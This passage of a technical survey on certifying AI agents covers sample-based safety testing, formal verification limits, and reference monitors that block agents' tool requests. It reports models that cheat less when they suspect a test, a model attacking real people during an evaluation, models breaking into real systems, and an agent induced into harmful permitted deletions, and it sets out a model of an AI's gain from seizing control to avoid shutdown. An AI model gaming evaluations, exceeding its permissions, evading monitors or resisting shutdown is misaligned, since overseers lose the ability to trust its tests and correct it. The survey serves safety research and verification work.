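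Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets with just two alternatives are enough, and that the error then falls faster as the bets get longer. One such bet is between an accident on the first attempt and no accident in $m$ attempts in a row. If the accident has probability 1 in 10,000, a perfect agent bets on no accident until $m$ reaches about 92,000, so on all shorter bets it makes the same choices as an agent that believes the accident is impossible.

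### Models that agents build and check as they go

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities produced by a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, describes environment models with formal guarantees as still "challenging to construct". It also states that current formal verification methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems will behave.

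Delgrange proposes that agents should learn models that a verifier can check. These "foundation world models" would persist from one task to the next, and each would include an estimate of its reliability. The proposal has four parts: rewards derived from a formal specification, verification throughout training, a running estimate of the gap between model and environment, and a language model that writes new models when the agent meets something unfamiliar.

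Suppose the warehouse robot finds a corridor blocked. The language model revises the task and writes a program in PRISM's modelling language that describes the new layout. A model checker tests the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples, which the language model uses to correct the program. The robot then acts on the result and collects new observations, and the process repeats.

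The model checker can show that a plan fails in the program, or that the program contradicts itself. It can't show that the corridor is really blocked, because its only input is the program. That evidence has to come from the robot's observations. If the language model can also revise the specification, it could drop a requirement that it should have kept. Delgrange acknowledges that models and specifications may drift and amplify errors, and that repeated verification may be too slow.

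Researchers have learned environment models whose error can be measured and used them to verify neural policies, though Delgrange considers the current error estimates too conservative and too dependent on fixed data. Safe policy improvement keeps every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it does better than the old one in all of them. This works for small problems with plenty of data. In 2026, Delgrange and two co-authors extended the technique to deep learning. They proved the theorems but have not yet provided a practical algorithm that plans with the learned model.

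If the whole system worked, the verifier would certify the main corridor but mark the robot's shortcut, the route with the forklifts, as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it.

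## Certifying from samples when there is no model

A certifier without an environment model can still run the agent many times and count its failures. This requires no knowledge of the agent's memory or environment, so an agent with $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contexts is no harder to test this way than one with four nodes.

Suppose each trial fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others. Then $N$ trials in a row all succeed with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. The certifier makes $N$ large enough to bring this down to some small $\delta$, which requires

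$$N \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the required number of trials without a failure is about $3/\varepsilon$. Claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials, and claiming that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one trial fails, the 1 in a million claim takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

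"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in a million or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being safe, because that also depends on how many unsafe agents people submit.

A thousand copies of the agent can finish 3 million trials in about two days if each trial takes a minute, but they need about eight years if each takes a day.

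Every trial also has to end, so 3 million one-hour trials without a failure let the certifier bound the chance of failure in the first hour but give no evidence about the second. A specification with no time limit, such as a bound on the chance that the agent ever fails, needs a different method.

### A door that may never open

*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies what a verifier can establish from samples alone about an agent's behavior over unlimited time. The policy is fixed and the world is a finite MDP. The verifier can let the agent act, see which state comes next and reset the system, but it never sees the transition probabilities. The specification is that the agent reaches a target with probability 1, for example that a delivery robot eventually gets back to its charger.

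The certificate for this is a ranking supermartingale. An ordinary supermartingale, the kind that bounds the chance of falling off a cliff, is a number whose expected value never rises. A ranking supermartingale has to fall. It gives each state a number $V(s)\ge 0$ and requires, for some fixed $c>0$ and every state outside the target,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,V(s') \le V(s) - c.$$

A nonnegative number can't keep falling by $c$ on average for ever, so the agent must reach the target. Suppose the robot is $n$ cells from its charger in a corridor, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Then $V(n)=n/0.9$, the expected number of moves left, works because it falls by exactly 1 on average with each attempt. A finite MDP has a certificate exactly when the agent is certain to reach the target from every state, and the expected time to the target is then a valid one.

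When the verifier knows the probabilities, checking the inequality is simple arithmetic. Akshay and colleagues use a three-state example to show what happens when the verifier doesn't know them. In the simplest version, the agent starts in $q_0$ and moves straight to $q_1$. At each step after that, it moves to the target $q_2$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise stays in $q_1$. The agent eventually reaches $q_2$ with probability 1 if $\varepsilon$ is above zero, however small, but never reaches it if $\varepsilon$ is zero.

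Suppose the verifier receives a candidate certificate with $V(q_0)=2$, $V(q_1)=1$ and $V(q_2)=0$. At the door, the expected value of $V$ after one step is $1-\varepsilon$, so $V$ falls by $\varepsilon$ on average. The candidate is therefore valid if $\varepsilon>0$ and invalid if $\varepsilon=0$, and the verifier has to find out which is true by watching the door.

If the door opens, the matter is settled. If it stays shut for all $N$ observations, the verifier has to reject the candidate, because a verifier that approved it would always be wrong about a door that can't open. But then it also rejects a valid certificate whenever a working door happens to stay shut $N$ times, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Keeping this error below $\delta$ requires

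$$N \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

This is the same formula as for the trials without a failure, but there the certifier chose $\varepsilon$ as the failure rate to rule out, and here $\varepsilon$ is unknown. With $\delta=0.05$, a door that opens one time in 100 takes about 300 observations, and one that opens one time in a billion takes about 3 billion. No verifier can confirm certificates of this kind with a sample budget that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and $\delta$, because some door always opens too rarely for that budget.

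Akshay and colleagues state the same limit for algorithms that have to find the certificate themselves. In this example a lucky guess could find it, since the values 2, 1 and 0 are right whenever the door can open at all, but a guess that nobody can confirm is of little use to a certifier.

The example is more worrying for safety if there is a staircase behind the door. The robot is then safe forever if $\varepsilon=0$ but certain to fall eventually if $\varepsilon$ is above zero. After 3 million steps without a fall, a certifier can say with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ is below 1 in a million. But if $\varepsilon$ is only just below that, the robot still has a 63% chance of falling in the next million steps.

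More computing power doesn't help with any of this. The undecidable questions about POMDPs start from a complete written model, and a machine that could finish an infinite search would answer them. The same machine still couldn't tell $\varepsilon=0$ from $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$ after a million observations of a shut door, because the observations fit both. In this example, the agent sees the full state, its policy is fixed, and there are only three states, so anyone who knew whether the door could open would have the answer at once.

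### Putting a floor under the probabilities

The theorem depends on transitions that can be arbitrarily rare. Akshay and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the verifier knows a positive lower bound $p_{\min}$ on all nonzero transition probabilities. If $p_{\min}=0.01$, a door that stays shut for 299 tries in a row probably can't open.

To get a full certificate, the method estimates all the transition probabilities from samples and calculates $V$, the expected time to the target in the estimated model. It then has to show that $V$ is also a certificate for the real system. Let $\eta$ be the total error in the estimated probabilities over all transitions, and let $B$ be the largest value of $V$. Replacing the estimated probabilities with the real ones changes the expected next value of $V$ by at most $B\eta$. Since $V$ falls by 1 per step on average in the estimated model, it falls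 by at least $1-B\eta$ on average in the real system, and the certificate is valid if $\eta<1/B$.

The assumption about $p_{\min}$ puts a limit on $B$. Let $D$ be the number of steps to the target by the shortest possible route from the worst state. From any state, the agent happens to follow its shortest route with probability at least $p_{\min}^D$, so in every block of $D$ steps it has at least that chance of arriving. The expected time is then at most $D/p_{\min}^D$. Estimated probabilities can come out a little lower than the real ones, so the paper uses $p_{\min}/2$ and arrives at the condition

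$$\eta < \frac{(p_{\min}/2)^D}{D}.$$

This guarantee can require an extremely large number of samples. In a world with 12 states, like the grid, and $p_{\min}=0.1$, the verifier has to assume the worst case of $D=11$, because $D$ depends on the transitions it is trying to learn. The total error must then be below about $4\times10^{-16}$. Since the error of an estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, that takes something like $10^{30}$ samples. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this exponential growth in $D$.

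They found in experiments that the certificates were much more robust than the theory guarantees. They calculated $V$ for seven small models, changed each model's probabilities slightly and checked whether $V$ was still a certificate. The table shows five of the seven models, and a positive number in the last column means that the certificate was still valid.

| Model | $\eta$ | $B$ | Guaranteed fall per step, $1-B\eta$ | Actual smallest fall |
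|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with 9 cells | 0.010 | 5.0 | 0.95 | 0.998 |
| Chain of 6 states | 0.010 | 15.7 | 0.84 | 0.997 |
| Cycle of 4 states, moves forward with probability 0.1 | 0.020 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| The same cycle, with probability 0.01 | 0.017 | 200 | −2.33 | 0.50 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 0.010 | 10,667 | −105.67 | 0.96 |

All seven certificates stayed valid, including three for which the theory gave no guarantee. The rare transition in the last model makes $B$ enormous, and the condition multiplies the error in every state by $B$, even in states that the transition barely affects. The experiments drew no samples, so they show how well certificates tolerate small errors but not how many samples are needed to make the errors that small.

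### Who could supply the floor

Akshay and colleagues call a known $p_{\min}$ a mild and standard assumption, and it often is for systems that people designed. For example, if a network protocol draws a random 16-bit number to decide how long to wait, each outcome has probability 1 in 65,536, and a programmer can read that in the code.

In an open environment, it is hard to see where a value for $p_{\min}$ would come from. Sampling can't provide it, because a transition that nobody has seen may have any probability, which was the original problem. The value also depends on how finely the model divides the world. Suppose an agent receives an email in one step out of ten. If the model distinguishes 1,000 kinds of email that can arrive, at least one kind has a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, and a finer division makes $p_{\min}$ even lower. So a certifier needs a list of states before $p_{\min}$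 has a definite value, and nobody has such a list for the internet.

If the certifier chooses a minimum probability and ignores anything rarer, the guarantee lapses as soon as an ignored event happens. If the ignored events have a total probability of 1 in a million per step, one of them will probably happen within a few million steps, so the guarantee again covers only a limited time instead of an unlimited one.

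The verifier can also avoid this problem by knowing which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are. Researchers call this setting a grey box. In a white box the probabilities are known too, and in a black box neither is known. In the door example, the verifier can settle the question in a grey box without any observations. The same is true of every finite MDP with a fixed policy, because whether the agent is certain to reach its target depends only on which transitions are possible. In a black box, the verifier has to infer the possible transitions from samples, and no number of samples guarantees that it has seen them all.

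### Claims that a fixed number of steps can settle

The same difficulty affects agents that learn. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a learning algorithm can be probably approximately correct (PAC) for specifications in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A PAC algorithm must return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose chance of satisfying the specification is within a chosen error of the best possible. The number of samples it needs must grow at most polynomially with the size of the environment, $1/\delta$ and the inverse of the error.

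They prove that a specification is learnable in this sense exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has met it. "The pole stays up for 100 steps" is therefore learnable, but "the car eventually reaches the goal" and "the robot never enters the pit" are not.

The proof uses pairs of environments that look alike. Imagine a room with two buttons. In the first environment, the left button takes the agent to the goal with probability $p$ and the right button drops it into a pit with probability $p$. In the second environment the buttons are swapped. Most of the time, pressing either button does nothing. Until something happens, the agent can only guess which button is the good one, and in at least one of the two environments it will guess right no more than half the time. The number of samples must therefore be at least

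$$\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)},$$

which is about 2.3 million for $\delta=0.05$ and $p$ of 1 in a million, and has no upper limit as $p$ shrinks. Yang and colleagues show how to build such a pair for every specification that no fixed number of steps can settle. They also ran several published learning algorithms on the two-button example with values of $p$ from 0.1 down to 0.001. As $p$ fell, the algorithms needed more and more samples to find a good policy 90% of the time.

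A time limit thus removes this barrier as well as undecidability, here because it limits how much an unseen transition can matter. If a fall has probability $10^{-9}$ per step, it adds at most $10^{-7}$ to the risk over 100 steps, so a certifier who tolerates a risk of 1 in a million can accept missing it. Discounting has a similar effect, and PAC algorithms for discounted rewards have existed for years.

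Yang and colleagues list some other ways around the theorem. One is to assume more about the environment, such as a minimum transition probability. Another is to let the algorithm report the best error bound it can get from its samples, though this may be the uninformative range from 0 to 1.

### Getting more out of each sample

Statistical model checking means verifying a system by running it and drawing statistical conclusions from the runs. For MDPs, most tools run the system and count the transitions, turn the counts into an interval for each transition probability, and solve the resulting interval MDP to get a range for the chance of success. If the range is too wide, they collect more samples and repeat the process.

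The number of samples needed depends heavily on the statistical method. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that most tools use Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula that gives wider intervals than necessary, especially for probabilities near zero. Showing with 95% confidence that an event has a probability below 1 in a million takes about 1.5 trillion observations without the event using Hoeffding's inequality, but only 3 million using the exact calculation at the start of this section. With better intervals and some use of the model's structure, Meggendorfer and colleagues cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

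Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a mistake in the correctness proofs of most earlier methods. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid if the certifier fixes the number of samples beforehand. These methods instead check whether the interval is narrow enough and continue sampling if it isn't. Every check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value, and with enough checks this will almost surely happen.

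Developers can make the same mistake with whole agents. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an agent, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in a million, and releases the first that completes 3 million trials without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

Kueffner and colleagues solve this problem for sampling with confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however many samples the certifier takes. The certifier can therefore check the results after every observation and stop at any time. Their tool needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art.

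These savings apply to transitions that the certifier already knows are possible. Kueffner and colleagues work with a grey box, and note that a black box needs a known $p_{\min}$ first. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) proves that $p_{\min}$ and upper limits on the numbers of states and actions are enough to bound the maximum probability of reaching a target, without storing a model. But according to Kueffner and colleagues, the method needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

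### Agents that suspect a test

All these bounds assume that the trials are independent and that they resemble the situations in which people will use the agent. These assumptions are usually reasonable for a motor or a pair of dice, but an advanced agent may notice that it is in a trial and behave differently.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this on two Anthropic models in an environment that tempts them to cheat. Adding one line, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour, cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it went only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. But if the effect is real, a certifier whose trials look like benchmarks could underestimate this model's rate of cheating by a factor of five, and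 running more of the same trials would only make the wrong number more precise.

Some evidence suggests that agents can behave worse in tests than in real use, so a safety margin that assumes they behave better in tests may not correct for the difference. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable situations from real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and its success rate moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that what an agent thinks a test is for matters more than whether it suspects it is being tested.

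An agent can also mistake real life for a test. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. In this case, the belief that nothing was real coincided with worse behaviour.

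A certifier might sort the trials by what the agent believed and count only those it took for real. Anthropic's audits of the later Mythos 5.2 include a similar step, in which an investigator uses tools that read the model's internal activity to look for signs that the model suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts scored high enough to indicate that the suspicion had shaped a concrete choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, and without that estimate nobody can correct the failure rate. Sorting by the agent's written reasoning may also become less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are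 weakening.

The $\varepsilon$ in the formula may have one value in trials and another in use. If an agent does harm only when it is convinced that nobody is testing it, then $\varepsilon$ is zero in every trial it recognises as a test, and 3 billion such clean trials are no better evidence of safety than 3 million. Knowing $p_{\min}$ doesn't help either, because the harmful transition is impossible in the system that the certifier samples.

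Independence is doubtful too, because rare failures tend to share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems. The search found four, or one in 120 million. All four came from evaluations by a single partner, which had told the model that it had no internet access and then connected it by mistake. An earlier search had already found three of the four among about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which the model might have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. The failure rate in future use depends mostly on how often similar mistakes happen, which we can't learn by counting transcripts.

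A test suite can have the same weakness. If a certifier writes 1,000 scenarios and runs each 3,000 times, the suite has 3 million trials but only 1,000 scenarios. Even if no run fails and the scenarios are a fair sample of real use, the certifier can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent would reliably fail in fewer than about 3 in 1,000 real scenarios.

The most representative trials are real tasks for real users. An operator who can reliably recognise failures and logs 3 million of these tasks without one has good evidence about that version of the agent in that period. But the agent had to do those 3 million tasks uncertified, and the count starts again with the next version.

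## Narrowing the claim to a boundary that can be modelled

An AI agent on a computer affects the outside world through a limited number of channels, such as tool calls, file changes and messages. In a factory, it may also set valves and motors. People designed these channels, so they usually know what a given request does, even if they have no model of the agent or the wider world. A certifier can therefore put a reference monitor on every channel, which is a program that checks each request before it takes effect and blocks any that would break the specification.

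The certificate holds for any agent behind the monitor, so nobody has to examine the agent's $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible contexts. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), for instance, the agent may propose any request it can express, and the guarantee is the same whether a bad request comes from an attack, a malfunction or ordinary work. The environment model also becomes much smaller, because it only has to describe the tools.

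### Labels that follow the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a company's inventory and upload status reports to an outside website, but must not upload the inventory. The agent uploads a report, copies the inventory over the report file, and tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor has to allow the first and block the second. It labels every file public or sensitive and passes the label on with each copy. The report file becomes sensitive when the agent overwrites it, so the monitor blocks the second upload. Copying the inventory through ten temporary files first wouldn't help the agent, because each copy would also be labelled sensitive.

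In general, the monitor keeps a state $s$, such as the list of labels, and a function $\Delta$ that gives the next state for each request $t$. Before a request runs, the monitor computes $\Delta(s,t)$. If the new state meets the specification, the monitor allows the request. Otherwise it discards the request and leaves the state unchanged. If the starting state meets the specification, so does every later state, however many requests the agent makes. The certificate then claims that no agent can do any harm at all, where harm is defined in terms of the monitor's state. The undecidability theorem doesn't rule out such claims, because it applies only when the probability limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

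The same approach works for physical equipment. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan maintenance, checks whether the values in a request are physically consistent with a calibrated model of the machine. Someone still has to build the model, but it covers one machine rather than the whole factory.

### Bounding the risk when the labels are uncertain

In practice, a classifier often labels which files are sensitive, and classifiers make mistakes. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can bound the risk of a request when it has only probabilities.

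Suppose an agent wants to send an outside service some text based on two messages, and the specification forbids this if either message refers to a certain company. A classifier gives a probability of 0.45 for the first message and 0.25 for the second. A monitor that treats anything below 0.50 as "no" clears both messages and allows the request. But one such message is enough to break the rule, and the probability that there is at least one can be as high as

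$$0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.$$

This worst case occurs if the two messages never both refer to the company. If they were independent, the probability would be $1-0.55\times0.75$, or about 0.59. If the second could refer to the company only when the first did, it would be 0.45. The monitor has no information about which case holds, so a sound monitor has to use 0.70. That exceeds the limit of 0.50, so it blocks the request.

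The same reasoning applies to tools that sometimes fail, such as one that redacts sensitive passages. An engineer first tests the tool on examples with known answers. If it fails in $k$ of $N$ independent trials, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound $u$ on its failure rate, which is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}u^i(1-u)^{N-i}=\alpha.$$

The bound holds with confidence $1-\alpha$. Two failures in 100 trials give a bound of about 0.062 at 95% confidence, roughly three times the observed rate. With no failures, the equation reduces to $(1-u)^N=\alpha$.

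The monitor also records how data flows through the tools. In one example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and emails the copy to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. A redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed. A merged file is sensitive if either part is, and a copy is sensitive if its source is. The email therefore leaks sensitive data if file B is sensitive, or if file A is sensitive and the redaction fails.

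To find the worst case, Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a linear program. The example involves six facts, each true or false: whether each of the five files is sensitive, and whether the redaction failed. That makes $2^6=64$ combinations. The program assigns an unknown probability $\mu(x)$ to each combination $x$ and computes

$$R^* = \max_{\mu}\sum_{x\,:\,\text{the emailed file is sensitive}}\mu(x).$$

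The probabilities must add up to 1, any combination that contradicts the data-flow rules must have probability zero, and the totals for the starting facts must match the known figures of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The answer is 0.300, because in the worst case the redaction fails only when file A is sensitive, and file B is never sensitive at the same time, so the risks of 0.1 and 0.2 add up.

If the monitor assumed independence, it would calculate a risk of $0.09+0.2-0.09\times0.2=0.272$. A rule that blocks any request with a risk of 30% or more would then let the email through. Independence is a poor assumption for tools that process the same data. Redacting a file twice with the same tool doesn't reduce a failure rate of 0.1 to 0.01 if the tool misses the same passage both times.

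The exact program has one unknown for each combination, so 40 facts give about a trillion unknowns. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a smaller program that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. For 40 facts that is 820 numbers. Pairs are enough to express the data-flow rules, because any rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. For the merged file, for example,

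$$\Pr(\text{merged}) = \Pr(\text{part 1}) + \Pr(\text{part 2}) - \Pr(\text{both}),$$

where each term is the probability that the file or files in question are sensitive.

The smaller program arranges these numbers in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative average square. Solvers can handle programs of this type in polynomial time. Every real distribution that fits the data also satisfies the new constraints, so the new maximum can't be lower than the exact one:

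$$R^* \le R^*_{\text{SDP}}.$$

Some matrices that satisfy the constraints don't correspond to any distribution, so the bound can be too high. The monitor may then block a harmless request, but it never allows one whose exact worst-case risk is above the limit.

### How tight the bound is

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark, each with an added final step that shares the result, and on 377 agent runs from the ATBench benchmark. They compared the method with Praline, an earlier tool that can also handle dependent facts; a simulation that assumes independence; and a monitor that turns each probability into a yes or no. The table gives the Intercode results, with ranges covering risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

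| Method | Violations blocked | Blocks that were justified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial-size program | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| Praline | 100% | 97–98% | 1.02 s |
| Simulation assuming independence | 60–70% | 100% | Not reported |
| Yes-or-no thresholds | 70–94% | 97–100% | Not reported |

On ATBench, the polynomial-size program again blocked every violation, and at least 98% of its blocks were justified. It took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 7.2 for Praline. On six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower, taking 1.9 seconds compared with Praline's 0.3.

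In these tests, a violation is a request whose exact worst-case risk is above the limit, so any sound upper bound blocks 100% of violations by definition. The more informative result is that the program blocked almost no other requests. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier and redaction probabilities for both agent benchmarks at random, and they left out tasks with more than 12 starting facts and rules because the exact program was too slow to check them. The bound is tight on small problems, and nobody has yet measured how many real leaks it would prevent.

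The bound gets looser as a run gets longer. If an agent merges 100 files, each sensitive with probability 0.01, the worst-case risk is 1. The risk would be about 0.63 if the files were independent, and 0.01 if they were always sensitive together. Solko-Breslin and colleagues report that on long runs the bound can rise to 1.0 even when all the starting probabilities are tiny. Even the exact program has this problem, because the looseness comes from assuming nothing about how the facts are related. An engineer who knows that some facts are independent, or tend to be true together, can add this to the program and get a tighter bound. Without such knowledge, the monitor eventually has to block everything or ask a person to approve each request.

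The method also assumes that an attacker can't influence when the tools fail. Suppose the redaction tool misses phone numbers spelled out in words. An agent that discovers this can spell out every number, so a tool that failed in one test out of ten would then fail every time. The certificate was supposed to hold for any agent, but it relies on failure rates that hold only for agents that don't exploit the tools' weaknesses. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest using the probabilities only for data from trusted sources, or training the classifiers to withstand manipulation, but they don't test either approach.

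Finally, the monitor needs an advance description of what each tool does. That is easy to write for a command that copies a file, but coding agents write and run their own scripts, and nobody can list the effects of all possible scripts.

### Running the script before deciding

Sistla and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, offer a way to handle scripts. Their monitor, Tether, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its system calls, and holds back its network traffic. From this record it infers which files the command read, changed or tried to send. If the effects meet the specification, Tether makes them permanent; otherwise, it discards them.

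No algorithm can always reconstruct exactly how data moved inside a script, so Tether over-approximates. If a script reads one file and then writes to another, the second file gets the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing.

Sistla and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove seven properties of their 24 rules, for action sequences of any length. One property is that data labelled secret never leaves the local network. The proofs apply to the inferred actions, so they hold for the real computer only if Tether infers every relevant effect. They tested whether it does, but did not prove it.

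On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks that consisted entirely of actions it can trace. It also blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). With its default settings, Claude Code's Auto Mode, a monitor based on a language model, blocked 92% of the same attacks and 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Sistla and colleagues gave it Tether's rules, it blocked fewer harmless runs (3.5%) but also fewer attacks (89%).

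Even a 4.7% false-alarm rate may be high in practice, because attacks are rare. If one run in 10,000 is an attack, Tether would raise about 465 false alarms for each real one. Tether also can't yet trace background processes or database queries, so an operator can only forbid them or let them run unchecked.

### ARIA's change of course

Some advocates of certifying advanced AI have also moved towards boundaries of this kind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers".

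In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA put the money into tools for modelling and verification instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

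ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page. Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director by May 2026, writes in that month's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The same month, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. In it, ARIA argues that the ways to attack software through a network are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable", because every such attack consists of bits that arrive at code. One suggested target is a remote-login server facing an attacker who can send it any bytes.

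This makes the environment easy to over-approximate. A certifier can assume that any bytes may arrive at a network port and still prove that nobody gets in without a valid key, regardless of who sends the bytes or why. The same approach fails for driving, because no driving policy passes if other drivers may do anything.

ARIA's call excludes attacks that trick people, as well as misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that attacks on code alone account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks, so preventing all of them would still leave most of that cost.

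The change of course is only weak evidence that modelling the wider world proved too hard. ARIA mainly cites the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, and Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices. Some of those systems would combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and the certificate would cover the combination. Modelling such fields takes a lot of work, though. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people in the biopharmaceutical supply chain and built a library of mathematical models of its processes.

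The new focus has not yet produced public results. As of November 2026, ARIA had still not named the cybersecurity teams on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". People will have to check those parts most carefully, because a proof checker can't detect omissions in a specification. ARIA therefore set aside £2–3 million for an independent team that will attack each verified component in every eight-week work cycle.

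*Agenra* (2026), which describes another monitor with a core verified in Lean, gives an example of a failed assumption. If someone tampers with a company's address book, the monitor can follow its rules and still approve a message to the wrong address.

### Harm through permitted actions

An agent can also do harm without breaking its monitor's rules. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that let an agent delete files only within a set scope. In 1,350 trials, the agent deleted nothing outside that scope. But in 31 of 42 trials of another kind, the testers got the agent to delete files within the scope, which the monitor allowed.

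The content of a permitted action can be harmful too. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested small language models behind several monitors. The one attack that still worked against the strictest monitor got the agent to put a false pressure reading in a report it was supposed to write. The file, tool and format were all correct, so stricter checks on them would not have stopped the attack. A coding agent can likewise put a deliberate flaw into a program it has permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that no formal monitor could judge 28% of the runs in one of their benchmarks and 22% in the other, because judging them requires understanding what the agent wrote.

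Harm can also build up over many steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that requests that are each permissible can add up to something that isn't. An agent allowed to make payments of up to £100 could empty an account by making thousands of them. A limit on the total would prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

The certifier can remove the agent's permission to edit the program, but this also prevents the agent from fixing it. Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted classifier that judges what an action means, with a guarantee that holds as long as the classifier is right. The classifier's error rate could in principle be included in the kind of bound that Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute. But the agent writes the text that the classifier judges, so the assumption that nobody can influence the classifier's errors would be hard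 to defend.

This matters most for an agent whose job is to give advice, because all its messages go through a permitted channel. A monitor can check that the messages contain no passwords or customer records, but it has no model of the people who act on the advice.

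## Judging the argument that hardness results rule certification out

A monitor at the boundary lets people use an uncertified agent. Several authors think people can do no better, because the limits of computation rule out certifying the agent itself. But most of their results, like the undecidability theorem for POMDPs, concern procedures that must give the right answer for every possible system, while a certifier usually has to judge one.

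### Predicting an optimal agent

In the model of *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an AI earns a reward $r$ at each step, and people shut it down with probability $p$ per step. The AI can also seize control at a one-off cost $C$, after which nobody can shut it down. If it discounts future rewards by $\gamma$ per step, its gain from seizing control is

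$$\Delta = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

The last term is the reward the AI would get by working until someone shuts it down. If $\Delta$ is negative, a rational AI leaves people in charge, so the certifier has to show that $\Delta$ is negative. With $\gamma=0.99$, $p=0.01$ and $r=1$, $\Delta$ is about $48.7-C$, so the AI gains from a takeover only if $C$ is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward.

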